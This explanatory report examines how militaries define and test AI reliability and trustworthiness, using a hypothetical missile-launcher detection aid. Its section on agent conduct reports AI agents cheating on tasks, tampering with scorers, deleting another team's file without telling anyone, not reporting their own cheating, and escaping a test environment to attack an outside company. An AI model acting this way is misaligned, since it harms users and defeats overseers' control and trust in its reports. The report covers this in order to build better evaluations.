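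On trust, the manual tells testers to evaluate the "existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system". But the crew that trusts the aid too much over forest also has confidence in it, so this item does not show whether trust is calibrated. Two other items on the list are more useful for that: whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected range of performance, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour.

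### NATO, Britain and the European Defence Agency

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its wording on reliability closely follows the Pentagon's, with two differences. NATO calls for testing of "safety, security, and robustness", where the Pentagon has "effectiveness" as the third item, and NATO also mentions its own or national certification procedures. A robust system can still be ineffective. For example, an aid that found 55 of every 100 launchers in every kind of terrain would be very robust, but it would miss too many to be much use.

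The UK Ministry of Defence set out five principles in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The reliability principle requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". They must perform as expected within acceptable limits, and the ministry must keep reviewing those limits as systems learn or move to new settings. In November 2024, a directive called JSP 936 turned the policy into rules for ministry staff. Under it, parts of the ministry appoint senior officers for responsible AI.

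JSP 936 uses "dependable AI" in its title to name the whole effort to adopt AI safely and responsibly. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper lists "dependability" as just one property among several, separate from reliability. The white paper is expert advice and does not bind the agency's member states.

| Document | What a reliable system needs | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
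| US principles (2020) | Defined uses, and lifelong testing of safety, security and effectiveness | How well it must do |
| US testing manual (2024) | The same, plus consistent and accurate outputs and quick recovery | How consistent, accurate and quick |
| NATO principles (2021) | Defined uses, and lifelong testing of safety, security and robustness | Whether it must also be effective |
| UK policy (2022) | Expected performance within acceptable limits, which the ministry keeps reviewing | What the limits are |
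| European white paper (2025) | Required predictions and decisions, "consistently correctly" | How often it may fail |

### Passing in one country and failing in another

Suppose a version of the launcher aid marks launchers accurately in desert searches but freezes every 20 hours on average. The army has listed desert search as the aid's use, tested it in the desert and recorded the freezes. That could satisfy the American principle of 2020. The aid would fail the British principle if the ministry's acceptable limits included finishing a ten-hour shift without freezing, because it has only a 61 per cent chance of doing so.

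Another version finds 92 of every 100 launchers on average but marks a launcher on one pass and misses the same one on the next. An evaluator using the European white paper could fail it for inconsistency. An American evaluator using only the 2020 wording might pass it, but one who also consulted the 2024 glossary might not.

The aid's failure to show why it draws a box also matters more in Britain, where the principle of understanding explicitly requires systems to be designed with a means of understanding them. The American "traceable" principle calls for personnel who understand the technology and records that can be audited, so a training course and detailed documentation might be enough. Britain's human-centricity principle also requires an assessment of the system's good and bad effects on people. If nobody had considered the villagers under the flight path, the aid would fall short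 of the British policy, although none of the five American principles directly requires that assessment.

These contrasts are based only on the principles. In a real purchase, the written requirement matters more, and two allies with different principles could sign identical requirements. The risk is greater when one ally relies on another's finding. A British official who received an American report that the aid was "reliable" would need to know which American definition the testers had used, and then check for anything the British rules add.

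### Responsible AI after January 2026

Responsible AI is the US Defense Department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO, the department's 2022 plan for it, called the Pathway, argues that Responsible AI builds trust, which overcomes hesitancy and so speeds adoption. Overcoming hesitancy is an awkward aim for anyone trying to calibrate trust, because hesitancy is sometimes the right response, as it is when the launcher aid is used over forest.

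The Department of War strategy of January 2026 changed what the term means. Under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", it requires AI models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses", and of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The strategy gave the department's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which became a primary criterion for buying models. It gave the acquisition office 180 days, until early July, to start putting "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

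Objectivity is partly testable. An evaluator can measure accuracy by asking a planning assistant a thousand factual questions and counting the wrong answers. It is harder to tell whether a wrong or reluctant answer comes from ideology. If the assistant warns that a school stands near a proposed target, one official may see a relevant fact and another may see tuning that interferes with planning. Anyone designing a benchmark would have to decide such cases before the test. The criterion hardly applies to the launcher aid, which only draws boxes.

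Freedom from usage policies depends on the contract, not on the model's performance. A company could sell the same model to two buyers and rule out certain uses in only one of the contracts. Every test result would be identical, but only the sale without those restrictions would meet the strategy's demand. A European army could therefore buy an assistant that the Pentagon must refuse. The exception is a limit that the company has trained into the model, because that does affect performance. If the assistant declines 3 of every 100 lawful requests, testers can count the refusals as failures.

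The strategy is also in tension with the 2020 principles, which it does not repeal. "Reliable" requires explicit, well-defined uses, while "any lawful use" leaves the use almost entirely undefined. The two are compatible if the department still defines and tests each use before fielding, but they conflict if officials treat the contract's broad permission as enough. The strategy orders the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with its directives, but does not specify what should happen to the principles. GAO's October 2026 account still describes Responsible AI as the way the department puts the principles into practice.

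### What the auditors found

GAO published its audit of the Pentagon's Responsible AI work on 14 October 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that 29 of the 64 lines of work in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were still incomplete in April 2026. The office responsible for the work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Its working council, where the services are supposed to share problems and methods, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

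Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that, during the months when the council did not meet, they had problems that collaboration could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting other organisations' practices while it built its own oversight. The council has met again since, but it has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

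GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) notes that three involved weapons for recognising targets or countering camouflage, which is close to what the launcher aid does. The answers appear in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

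| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Do any of the project's requirements match the department's Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

The second row bears directly on the "reliable" principle, which requires testing and assurance across a system's whole life cycle. An office can't be sure of meeting that requirement if it doesn't know whether anyone will monitor the system in service. The first row concerns six organisational "tenets", such as governance and the workforce, so it doesn't show that four projects ignored the five principles.

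Bot Mutiny describes two written responses that point to obstacles more staff alone would not remove. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. The Air Force reported that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. "Traceable" calls for auditable data sources, and the testing manual tells program managers to get testers access to training data. A service that has already bought a closed model may be unable to provide either.

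The survey took place in the summer of 2025, before the new strategy, so its results can't be used to judge what the strategy changed. GAO also cautioned that ten projects cannot represent the 378 the department had counted. The staffing and progress figures are more recent and cover the whole office. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to deal with the staffing problem. But AI office officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

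Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET told Oliverio that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Testers would then be the obvious people to assess it, since they already have to report on effectiveness. Effectiveness would cover most of "reliable" and "governable". It fits "equitable" less well, because an aid can help a unit complete its mission and still mark one region's farm lorries far more often than another's.

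### Anthropic and the department

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, soon resisted the demand for "any lawful use". Early in 2026 it rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance inside the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

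Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement on 26 February that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He allowed that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable.

The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that it did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement and had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal. He said the department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let a company dictate the terms on which it makes operational decisions. The department did not claim in its response that current models were reliable enough. In June, a department official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator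 and the chain of command" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

In these statements, the two sides disagreed mainly about who decides, and barely about reliability. If the department had no plans for such weapons, a contract that ruled them out would have barely constrained it at the time. But no American law bans fully autonomous weapons. The main restraint is the department's own policy, which it can rewrite, so "all lawful purposes" would cover such a weapon as soon as the policy allowed it.

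How a system would perform and who may forbid its use are separate questions, as an invented case shows. If the launcher aid were connected directly to a missile battery, with no analyst, in the region with 100 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, it would fire at 95 launchers and 495 other vehicles, given enough missiles. Anyone with the test data can check that forecast, and a general, an engineer and a senator should all get the same answer. They could still disagree about whether the contractor, the department or Congress should have the power to forbid the connection.

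Testers can measure how often a weapon would be wrong, but someone has to decide what error rate counts as "reliable enough". Amodei's statement gave no rate, task or conditions, so an evaluator could not confirm or refute it as written. His claim is plausible for language models, given how often current ones fail when every try must succeed. It would be harder to defend for a system that only shoots down incoming rockets at sea, with few civilians nearby.

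The main argument for letting the supplier set limits is that it knows the model best. Manufacturers routinely state what their products are not fit for, and a company may also refuse to take part in something it considers dangerous. The arguments against are that voters can't remove a chief executive and that a company can't see the classified facts behind a mission. The supplier would also be a source of failure if it could withdraw its model halfway through an operation.

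Part of the dispute could be handled the way the aircraft industry handles flight limits. The maker would state the conditions in which its evidence holds, and public officials in the department would decide whether to use the system outside them and would answer for the result. This wouldn't satisfy a company that objects to the use itself, even if the weapon works well.

The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such a label concerns the danger of depending on a supplier, not how often Claude makes mistakes, though someone who saw the word "risk" in a purchasing file could easily confuse the two. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms limits, calls the measures against the company unprecedented and coercive. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and on 13 October 2026 it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according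 to Bot Mutiny.

### New definitions from the White House

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four words.

| Term | Meaning in the memorandum | For the launcher aid |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | It runs and marks launchers over desert as the contract specifies |
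| Robustness | Maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | It still finds launchers over forest, even if the army bought it for desert |
| Steerability | People can shape the system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Engineers can retrain it to ignore wrecked launchers |
| Controllability | People can monitor the system and take corrective action | The crew can see that it is marking silos and stop using it |

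The memorandum's definition of reliability is much closer to the engineering meaning than the 2020 principle was, but it does not specify a period of time. The aid that freezes every 20 hours on average has a 95 per cent chance of running without a freeze for one hour, 61 per cent for a ten-hour shift and 30 per cent for a full day. A contractor could quote the first figure and an analyst the last, and both would be using the definition correctly.

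"A level of performance" has a similar gap. It doesn't specify which level, so the aid's rate of 55 launchers in 100 over forest would qualify. However, the memorandum also covers circumstances outside the intended operating conditions, whereas the 2020 principle confined testing to defined uses.

The memorandum never calls an AI system trustworthy. It uses "trust" to mean the public's trust in the armed forces, which it attributes to the chain of command and to accountability. This avoids the argument over whether a machine can deserve trust, but it also means the newest American definitions don't help a tester who has to report on trustworthiness.

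The memorandum supports the department's position on authority. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also move to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with waivers of up to a year. The clause on modification could also help testers, because a supplier could no longer quietly replace the model they had tested.

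### The directive on autonomous weapons

The memorandum also required the department to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year. The update was due by 3 September. As of early December 2026, there was no public report that the new version had been issued, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not ban autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must work as expected in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator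 for further input. These conditions are closer to testable requirements than any of the general principles, but they do not specify a failure rate.

The department's public account of the directive is less precise than the text. The official who spoke to NOTUS in June said the department maintains in the directive that a human has always been "in the loop", but the text does not use that test. A commander could exercise human judgment by choosing when and where to activate a weapon that then picks its own targets, but many people would say nobody was in the loop when it fired.

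In a letter to the department, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned the speed of the rewrite and asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing attacks on American troops. He also warned that host countries might restrict American bases or overflights after an accident, which would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing one. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. Armed forces have strong reasons to avoid weapons that fail, but those reasons do not guarantee reliability. The Patriot crews of 2003 had strong reasons to avoid shooting down friendly aircraft, yet did so because of problems with their training and equipment.

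Even the scope of the directive is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions but keeping their structure. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favours a larger change, which would count the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. The present directive probably doesn't cover the launcher aid, because it is software on a ground station with no weapon attached. The CSIS proposal might cover it, and its testers would then have to meet rules written for weapons.

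### What Congress has ordered

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. A team led by the department's AI office has until June 2027 to write the framework, which must cover performance, testing and ethical principles, among other subjects. Until then, each program has to choose among the existing definitions.

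The June memorandum told the department and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days, or by early October. White House officials will review the methods, parts of which may stay classified. A contractor could then face the operational-testing manual, the new framework and a set of methods it isn't cleared to read, and "reliable" might not mean the same thing in all three.

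The Senate's version of the act for fiscal 2027 would put some of the testing rules from Directive 3000.09 into law, according to NOTUS. The department would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

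Putting such rules into law would stop the department from rewriting them alone, but it would do less to settle what they mean. The bill does not specify what human judgment would involve, so a tester could not tell whether an analyst who confirms a box every few seconds is exercising enough of it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Her objection would apply just as much to a weapon that never made a mistake, so no level of reliability would resolve it.

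## Writing a definition that can be tested

Tests of the launcher aid might produce separate results for missed launchers, false alarms, stoppages, confidence scores and analysts' behaviour. The official who receives them has to make one decision, so a definition needs a rule for combining them. A program can add the results into a weighted score, set a minimum for each property, or build an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a stated claim about the system is true in stated conditions.

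### Scores and minimums

A weighted score multiplies each result by a number that reflects its importance, then adds the products. Suppose an army has to choose between two aids. (These figures, like the others for the aid in this section, are invented.)

| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers that the aid marks | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong marks that analysts reject | 50% | 80% |
| Score with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | 78 | 73 |
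| Score with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 | 66 | 76 |

Aid A wins with the first pair of weights and Aid B with the second, although the test results are the same. The ranking changes when the weight on finding launchers passes 0.6. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, one extra point of launchers found counts for as much as 2.3 extra points of wrong marks rejected. Choosing those weights means judging how much danger to farmers the army will accept to protect its own troops. An official who sees only the final scores, 78 against 73, can't tell that anyone made this judgement.

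The choice of scale can have the same effect. With equal weights, Aid B wins by 75 to 70. But the army might consider an aid worthless if it finds only half the launchers, and therefore rescale the first row so that 50 per cent scores 0 and 100 per cent scores 100. Aid A's 90 per cent would then become 80 points and Aid B's 70 per cent would become 40. With the weights still equal, Aid A would win by 65 to 60.

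Because a score is a weighted sum, an aid that gets zero for whether the analyst can switch it off still scores 90 out of 100 if it gets 100 on nine other properties of equal weight.

Setting a minimum for each property prevents this. The minimums are value choices too, but everyone can see them, and the army can set them before it knows the results. However, they don't account for how far a system exceeds or misses them. If the army requires 85 per cent in the first row and 75 per cent in the second, both aids fail, and the army has to relax a minimum or wait for a better aid.

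A definition with many minimums can also exclude good systems by chance. Suppose it has nine minimums, and a system that deserves to pass has a 95 per cent chance of passing the test for each one. If the results are independent, the system has only a 63 per cent chance of passing all nine. Larger tests reduce this risk but cost more. An army can also combine the two methods, using a few minimums to exclude unacceptable aids and a score to choose among the rest.

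### The Pentagon's 2025 metric

In September 2025, Pomales and Charnetzki of the research organisation MITRE presented a trustworthiness metric consisting of checklists about how a team builds its system. The test lead completes the checklists with the program's managers and technical experts. They can repeat them at different stages, but the last round has to come before the program settles its test strategy.

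One checklist covers the detailed requirements that a program office derives from its broad ones. It has 14 items, including whether end users helped develop the requirements, whether the requirements provide for activity logs, and whether they define what the system does outside the model's safe limits. Each answer leads to advice for testers. For example, if the team has procedures for replacing the model, an AI specialist should examine them. If it has none, testers should ask for a demonstration of retraining and redeployment during live testing and note any risk to the mission.

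Pomales and Charnetzki describe the metric as quantitative, but its output is a set of recommendations. The launcher aid could satisfy all 14 items and still find only 55 of every 100 launchers over forest, because no item sets a required level of performance. A careless team could also happen to build an aid that works well. The metric is more useful for deciding where to look for problems. A tester with two weeks on the range would want to know if nobody had planned for retraining, and a program that learns this early can still fix it cheaply. The slides also include a request for partners to validate the recommendations in pilot projects, so the link between good answers and better systems or tests had not yet been shown.

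### What an assurance case has to prove

Safety and cybersecurity engineers use assurance cases routinely. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, recommends them for AI and starts with a definition in three parts. A system is trustworthy to the extent that:

- it dependably does its intended job well when people employ it correctly
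- it dependably avoids doing undesirable things when people employ it correctly
- the people it is intended to work with will dependably employ it correctly.

The third part can rule out a system that works perfectly on its own. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs a person to take over suddenly after hours of boredom. People are very bad at this, so the car can't be trustworthy however well it drives the rest of the time. Tate also describes AI systems that helped doctors find cancers in medical images during controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. An army that watched analysts use the launcher aid only during a formal trial could likewise overestimate how much it helps in ordinary use.

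The calibrated-trust center's guidebook on autonomous weapons also covers both the machine and its user, with recommendations on development and testing that emphasise "system trustworthiness and operator trust" (*CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, 2026). Tate's definition gives a reason to separate the two in a test report, because a crew could still misuse a sound weapon.

Even a trustworthy system isn't ready for use until someone in authority knows it is trustworthy. Tate compares AI to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts.

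### Building the case step by step

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a process for the Pentagon. The team came from the Pentagon's AI office, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. A program first plans the case, then builds it through repeated tests and improvements, and maintains it while the system is in service. For the launcher aid, part of the case might read as follows.

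The framework starts with the same top-level claim for every system, that within its defined scope and throughout its life it "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". The program then divides this into narrower claims that testers can check. One might be that the aid marks at least 85 per cent of launchers over open desert in daylight.

The argument is the set of reasons why a certain kind of evidence would support the claim. Here the reasons might be that the test flights resemble the planned missions, the contractor has never seen the images, a second team checked the labels, and the army will field the same version. Writing these reasons down separately lets a reviewer challenge each one.

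Suppose testers make 100 independent flights, each over one launcher, and the aid marks the launcher on 92 of them. This result shows with 95 per cent confidence that the aid's true recall is at least 86 per cent, so it supports the claim. It would not support a claim of 90 per cent at that confidence, although it would meet a contract that required 90 per cent without specifying a confidence level.

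Some doubt remains after testing, because the enemy may have a kind of netting that the testers didn't, and nobody flew in a dust storm. The program's staff reduce the doubts they can, perhaps by forbidding use in dust storms, and record the rest for the official who has to accept or refuse them. Kapusta and colleagues start from the view that no system is free of risk. The official therefore has to judge whether the known risks are tolerable and whether the staff understand them well enough.

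A reviewer can weaken the case without disputing its numbers, for example by showing that the 100 launchers came from only ten flights, a finding that would not change a weighted score.

An assurance case can also expose dangers that no specialist is checking for. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose security testers look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may be satisfied, though neither has asked whether false sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. Adding their results into a single score would not reveal the gap. Tate argues that engineers could assess safety and performance separately for toasters and telephones, but that in sophisticated autonomous systems such properties affect one another.

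Each audience also needs its own case, and some audiences respond to things that no tester would measure. Tate recalls that when American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That might reassure passengers but was irrelevant to regulators.

The method's main weakness is that the people who build a case usually want it approved. Kapusta and colleagues leave developers to set the criteria by which others express their confidence. They set no required levels of performance or risk and acknowledge that programs will need more detail to apply the process. They call a system "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in it and have accepted the case, so lenient reviewers could assure a poor system. Tate's requirement that the confidence be justified gives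 a stricter reviewer grounds to object.

An army can reduce this problem by appointing reviewers from outside the program and writing its minimums into the case as claims. The case then has to show why each test result is believable, and a persuasive argument can't make up for a missed minimum.

### A completed definition for the launcher aid

A definition that evaluators can use has nine parts. The thresholds below are illustrative, and an army would set its own after talking to its analysts, commanders and lawyers.

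| What the definition must state | For the launcher aid |
|---|---|
| The task and what counts as failure | It marks missile launchers in drone images for an analyst to confirm or dismiss. Failures are a missed launcher, a mark on anything else, and a stoppage of more than one minute |
| Operating conditions, including the enemy | Open desert in daylight, the present camera, five listed types of launcher, and an enemy who uses netting and decoys. Forest, snow and dust storms are excluded |
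| Performance, with its uncertainty | With 95% confidence, it marks at least 85% of launchers overall and 70% of those under netting, marks no more than 1% of other vehicles and 30% of decoys, and has at least a 95% chance of finishing a ten-hour shift without a stoppage |
| Severity of errors | One missed launcher is as bad as twenty ordinary false alarms. A false alarm beside a school or hospital that an analyst confirms is a severe error, and testers must see none in 300 staged cases |
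| Usable confidence signals | Of the marks with at least 90% stated confidence, at least 85% are right when launchers are as rare as the army expects. The aid warns the analyst when images show excluded conditions |
| Measured operator reliance | Over full shifts, trained analysts accept at least 90% of correct marks, reject at least 60% of wrong ones, and make fewer serious errors than they do without the aid |
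| Conduct within instructions, and the ability to stop | The software reads only its assigned images and writes only to the analyst's screen and a log. The analyst can switch it off within five seconds |
| Legal limits and a responsible person | No mark leaves the ground station until an analyst confirms it, and any strike still needs the usual legal review. A named officer owns the approval |
| Events that end the approval | A changed model or camera, a new type of launcher or countermeasure, a monthly check that finds recall below 85%, any severe error, or twelve months without a full test |

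This definition resolves several earlier puzzles. An aid that marked 92 launchers in 100 over desert would meet the overall minimum for recall, but crews could not use it over forest, so nobody would have to debate whether it was trustworthy there. The version that freezes every 20 hours on average would fail the requirement for ten-hour shifts. The definition does not cover the contractor who kept quiet about the forest results, so an army that cares about such silence should add a duty to disclose known weaknesses.

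Writing the parts down together can also reveal conflicts between them. Suppose the aid's confidence scores are accurate and it gives a vehicle a probability p of being a launcher. If a miss is as bad as twenty false alarms, leaving the vehicle unmarked has an expected harm of 20p, and marking it has an expected harm of 1 − p. The aid should therefore mark the vehicle whenever 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 5 per cent). Many marks made at such low probabilities would be wrong, and the aid might exceed its 1 per cent limit on false alarms. The army would then have to change the ratio or the limit, preferably before the contractor builds anything.

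Some parts of the definition need more than a test. Engineers can check that the software holds back an unconfirmed mark, but lawyers have to decide whether a strike is lawful. The responsible officer matters because people can otherwise assume that a check is someone else's job, as Central Command's staff and Palantir apparently did before the strike at Minab. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unanticipated risk. The illustrative definition is stricter because approval ends when a listed event occurs, and the officer must then renew it.

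### Measuring an agent's conduct

The conduct row is short for the launcher aid because an image model only draws boxes. AI agents choose their own steps, so an agent could finish a task by a method its user would have forbidden. For example, a planning agent that has to produce a supply plan that passes an automatic fuel check could find a better route or edit the fuel figures. Both plans would pass, but the second would leave vehicles stranded.

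The AI security company Gray Swan measures how often agents take such shortcuts. In December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported further results from the same test, including results for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

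| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. A tester who checked only the free space would have marked the task a success.

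The gap between the best and worst models is large enough to affect what an army buys, but smaller gaps may be due to chance. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so an army would want to repeat the tests that matter to it.

An average over scenarios can also hide a high rate of cheating on one of them. An agent would score 0.8 per cent if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. If that one scenario resembled fuel planning, a supply officer who relied on the average would badly underestimate the risk. Even if the rate were 0.8 per cent on every scenario, the agent would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once over 100 independent tasks that offered the same temptations.

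An agent's conduct also depends on the other agents it works with. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. A result for a single agent therefore can't support a claim about a team, and the operating conditions should specify how many agents will work together and what they can see of each other's work.

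Testers can't rely on an AI agent to report its own cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat in the institute's cybersecurity tests. The models did not consistently report this when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems and set off a security alert.

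AISI combines automatic monitoring with human review of the records, but its monitor may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. Army testers could put an answer file in a folder the agent is ordered not to open, and log every attempt to open it. This would give a firm count for the planted shortcuts but wouldn't detect shortcuts the testers didn't think of.

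The ability to stop an agent needs its own test, because the agent may escape the environment its operators put it in. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A stop button that only sends the agent an instruction would be a weak safeguard in such a case, so testers should check that operators can cut off the agent's access to computers and networks from outside.

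A conduct requirement for a planning agent might be, for example, that it takes no forbidden shortcut in 300 independent runs covering typical staff tasks, with as many other agents present as in service. If the agent passed, the calculation for failure-free trials would give 95 per cent confidence that it takes forbidden shortcuts in no more than about 1 per cent of such runs.

### Is it too slow?

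A nine-part definition looks hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's order to field new commercial models within 30 days. Testing the requirement for ten-hour shifts alone takes about 584 hours of running without a stoppage, or about 24 days on one ground station.

That time depends largely on how testers organise the work. Six stations could collect the hours in about four days if testers restarted them every ten hours, provided that the army's crews did the same. If the crews ran their stations for longer, the short test runs could miss a fault that grows with running time, like the one in the Patriot battery in 1991. A narrow definition also saves time, because if it covers only desert in daylight, testers can leave forest and snow for later.

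Kapusta and colleagues expect most of the gain in speed to come from clear and consistent requirements. Their process also reuses evidence a program already has from safety, cybersecurity and other reviews, so developers don't repeat a test for each office. This is plausible, but they give no figures for the time saved. Tate adds that each decision needs its own case. Permission to try a system on a test range requires different evidence from permission to field it, so developers can start learning from range tests before the case for fielding is complete.

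Testing still takes time, and an army that urgently needs an aid may have to use one without the evidence. The commander can then at least use the definition to see which parts nobody has checked.

### Does it invite teaching to the test?

Contractors build what the buyer measures. If the definition lists five types of launcher, a contractor may train the aid on those five and neglect every other type. AI agents can also exploit a test even when nobody intends them to. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work.

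The army can publish its requirements and still hide the test cases. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, and the Pentagon's manual already requires a dataset that only testers may see. Pairing recall with a limit on false alarms also helps. A contractor could raise recall by having the aid mark every vehicle, but the aid would then exceed that limit.

Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading when agents share their work. In Vaid's experiments, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Testers should keep rejected solutions out of any record that other agents can read.

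These measures can't protect a quality that the definition leaves out. If the definition doesn't cover how easily technicians can repair the ground station, a contractor has little reason to spend money on making repairs easier. The monthly checks and analysts' complaints can reveal such omissions after fielding, and the army can then add the missing qualities to the next version.

### What about rare failures?

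The definition allows no severe errors in 300 staged cases. Passing that test is evidence that the severe-error rate is at most about 1 per cent. If analysts face 1,000 similar cases in a year, ten severe errors would still be consistent with the test result, and each might contribute to a strike beside a school. Testing more cases would lower the limit but never to zero, and testers can only stage dangers they have thought of.

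This objection is correct, and it applies to every definition that relies on testing. A definition should state the gap openly. NIST's *Measure*, part of a guide to the agency's AI framework, tells organisations to document the risks and characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. In an assurance case, these unmeasured risks and characteristics become part of the remaining doubt that the responsible officer has to accept or refuse.

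The army can also limit the harm from a failure that it can't measure. It might require a second analyst to check every mark near a school, using a recent image and without seeing the first analyst's decision. If the second analyst caught 90 per cent of the severe errors, only one in ten would remain. The second analyst would catch far fewer if both tended to make the same mistake, so testers should measure the pair together.

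### Why keep the word at all?

Once the nine parts are written down, an army could delete "trustworthy" from the contract without losing anything a tester can use. Tate partly supports this view, and considers it wrong to speak of "building in" trust as if it were a feature like the accuracy of a watch, because trust also depends on the people who use, regulate or live alongside a system. An assurance case instead lists who needs to be confident in which claim, how confident they need to be, and what evidence would justify that confidence.

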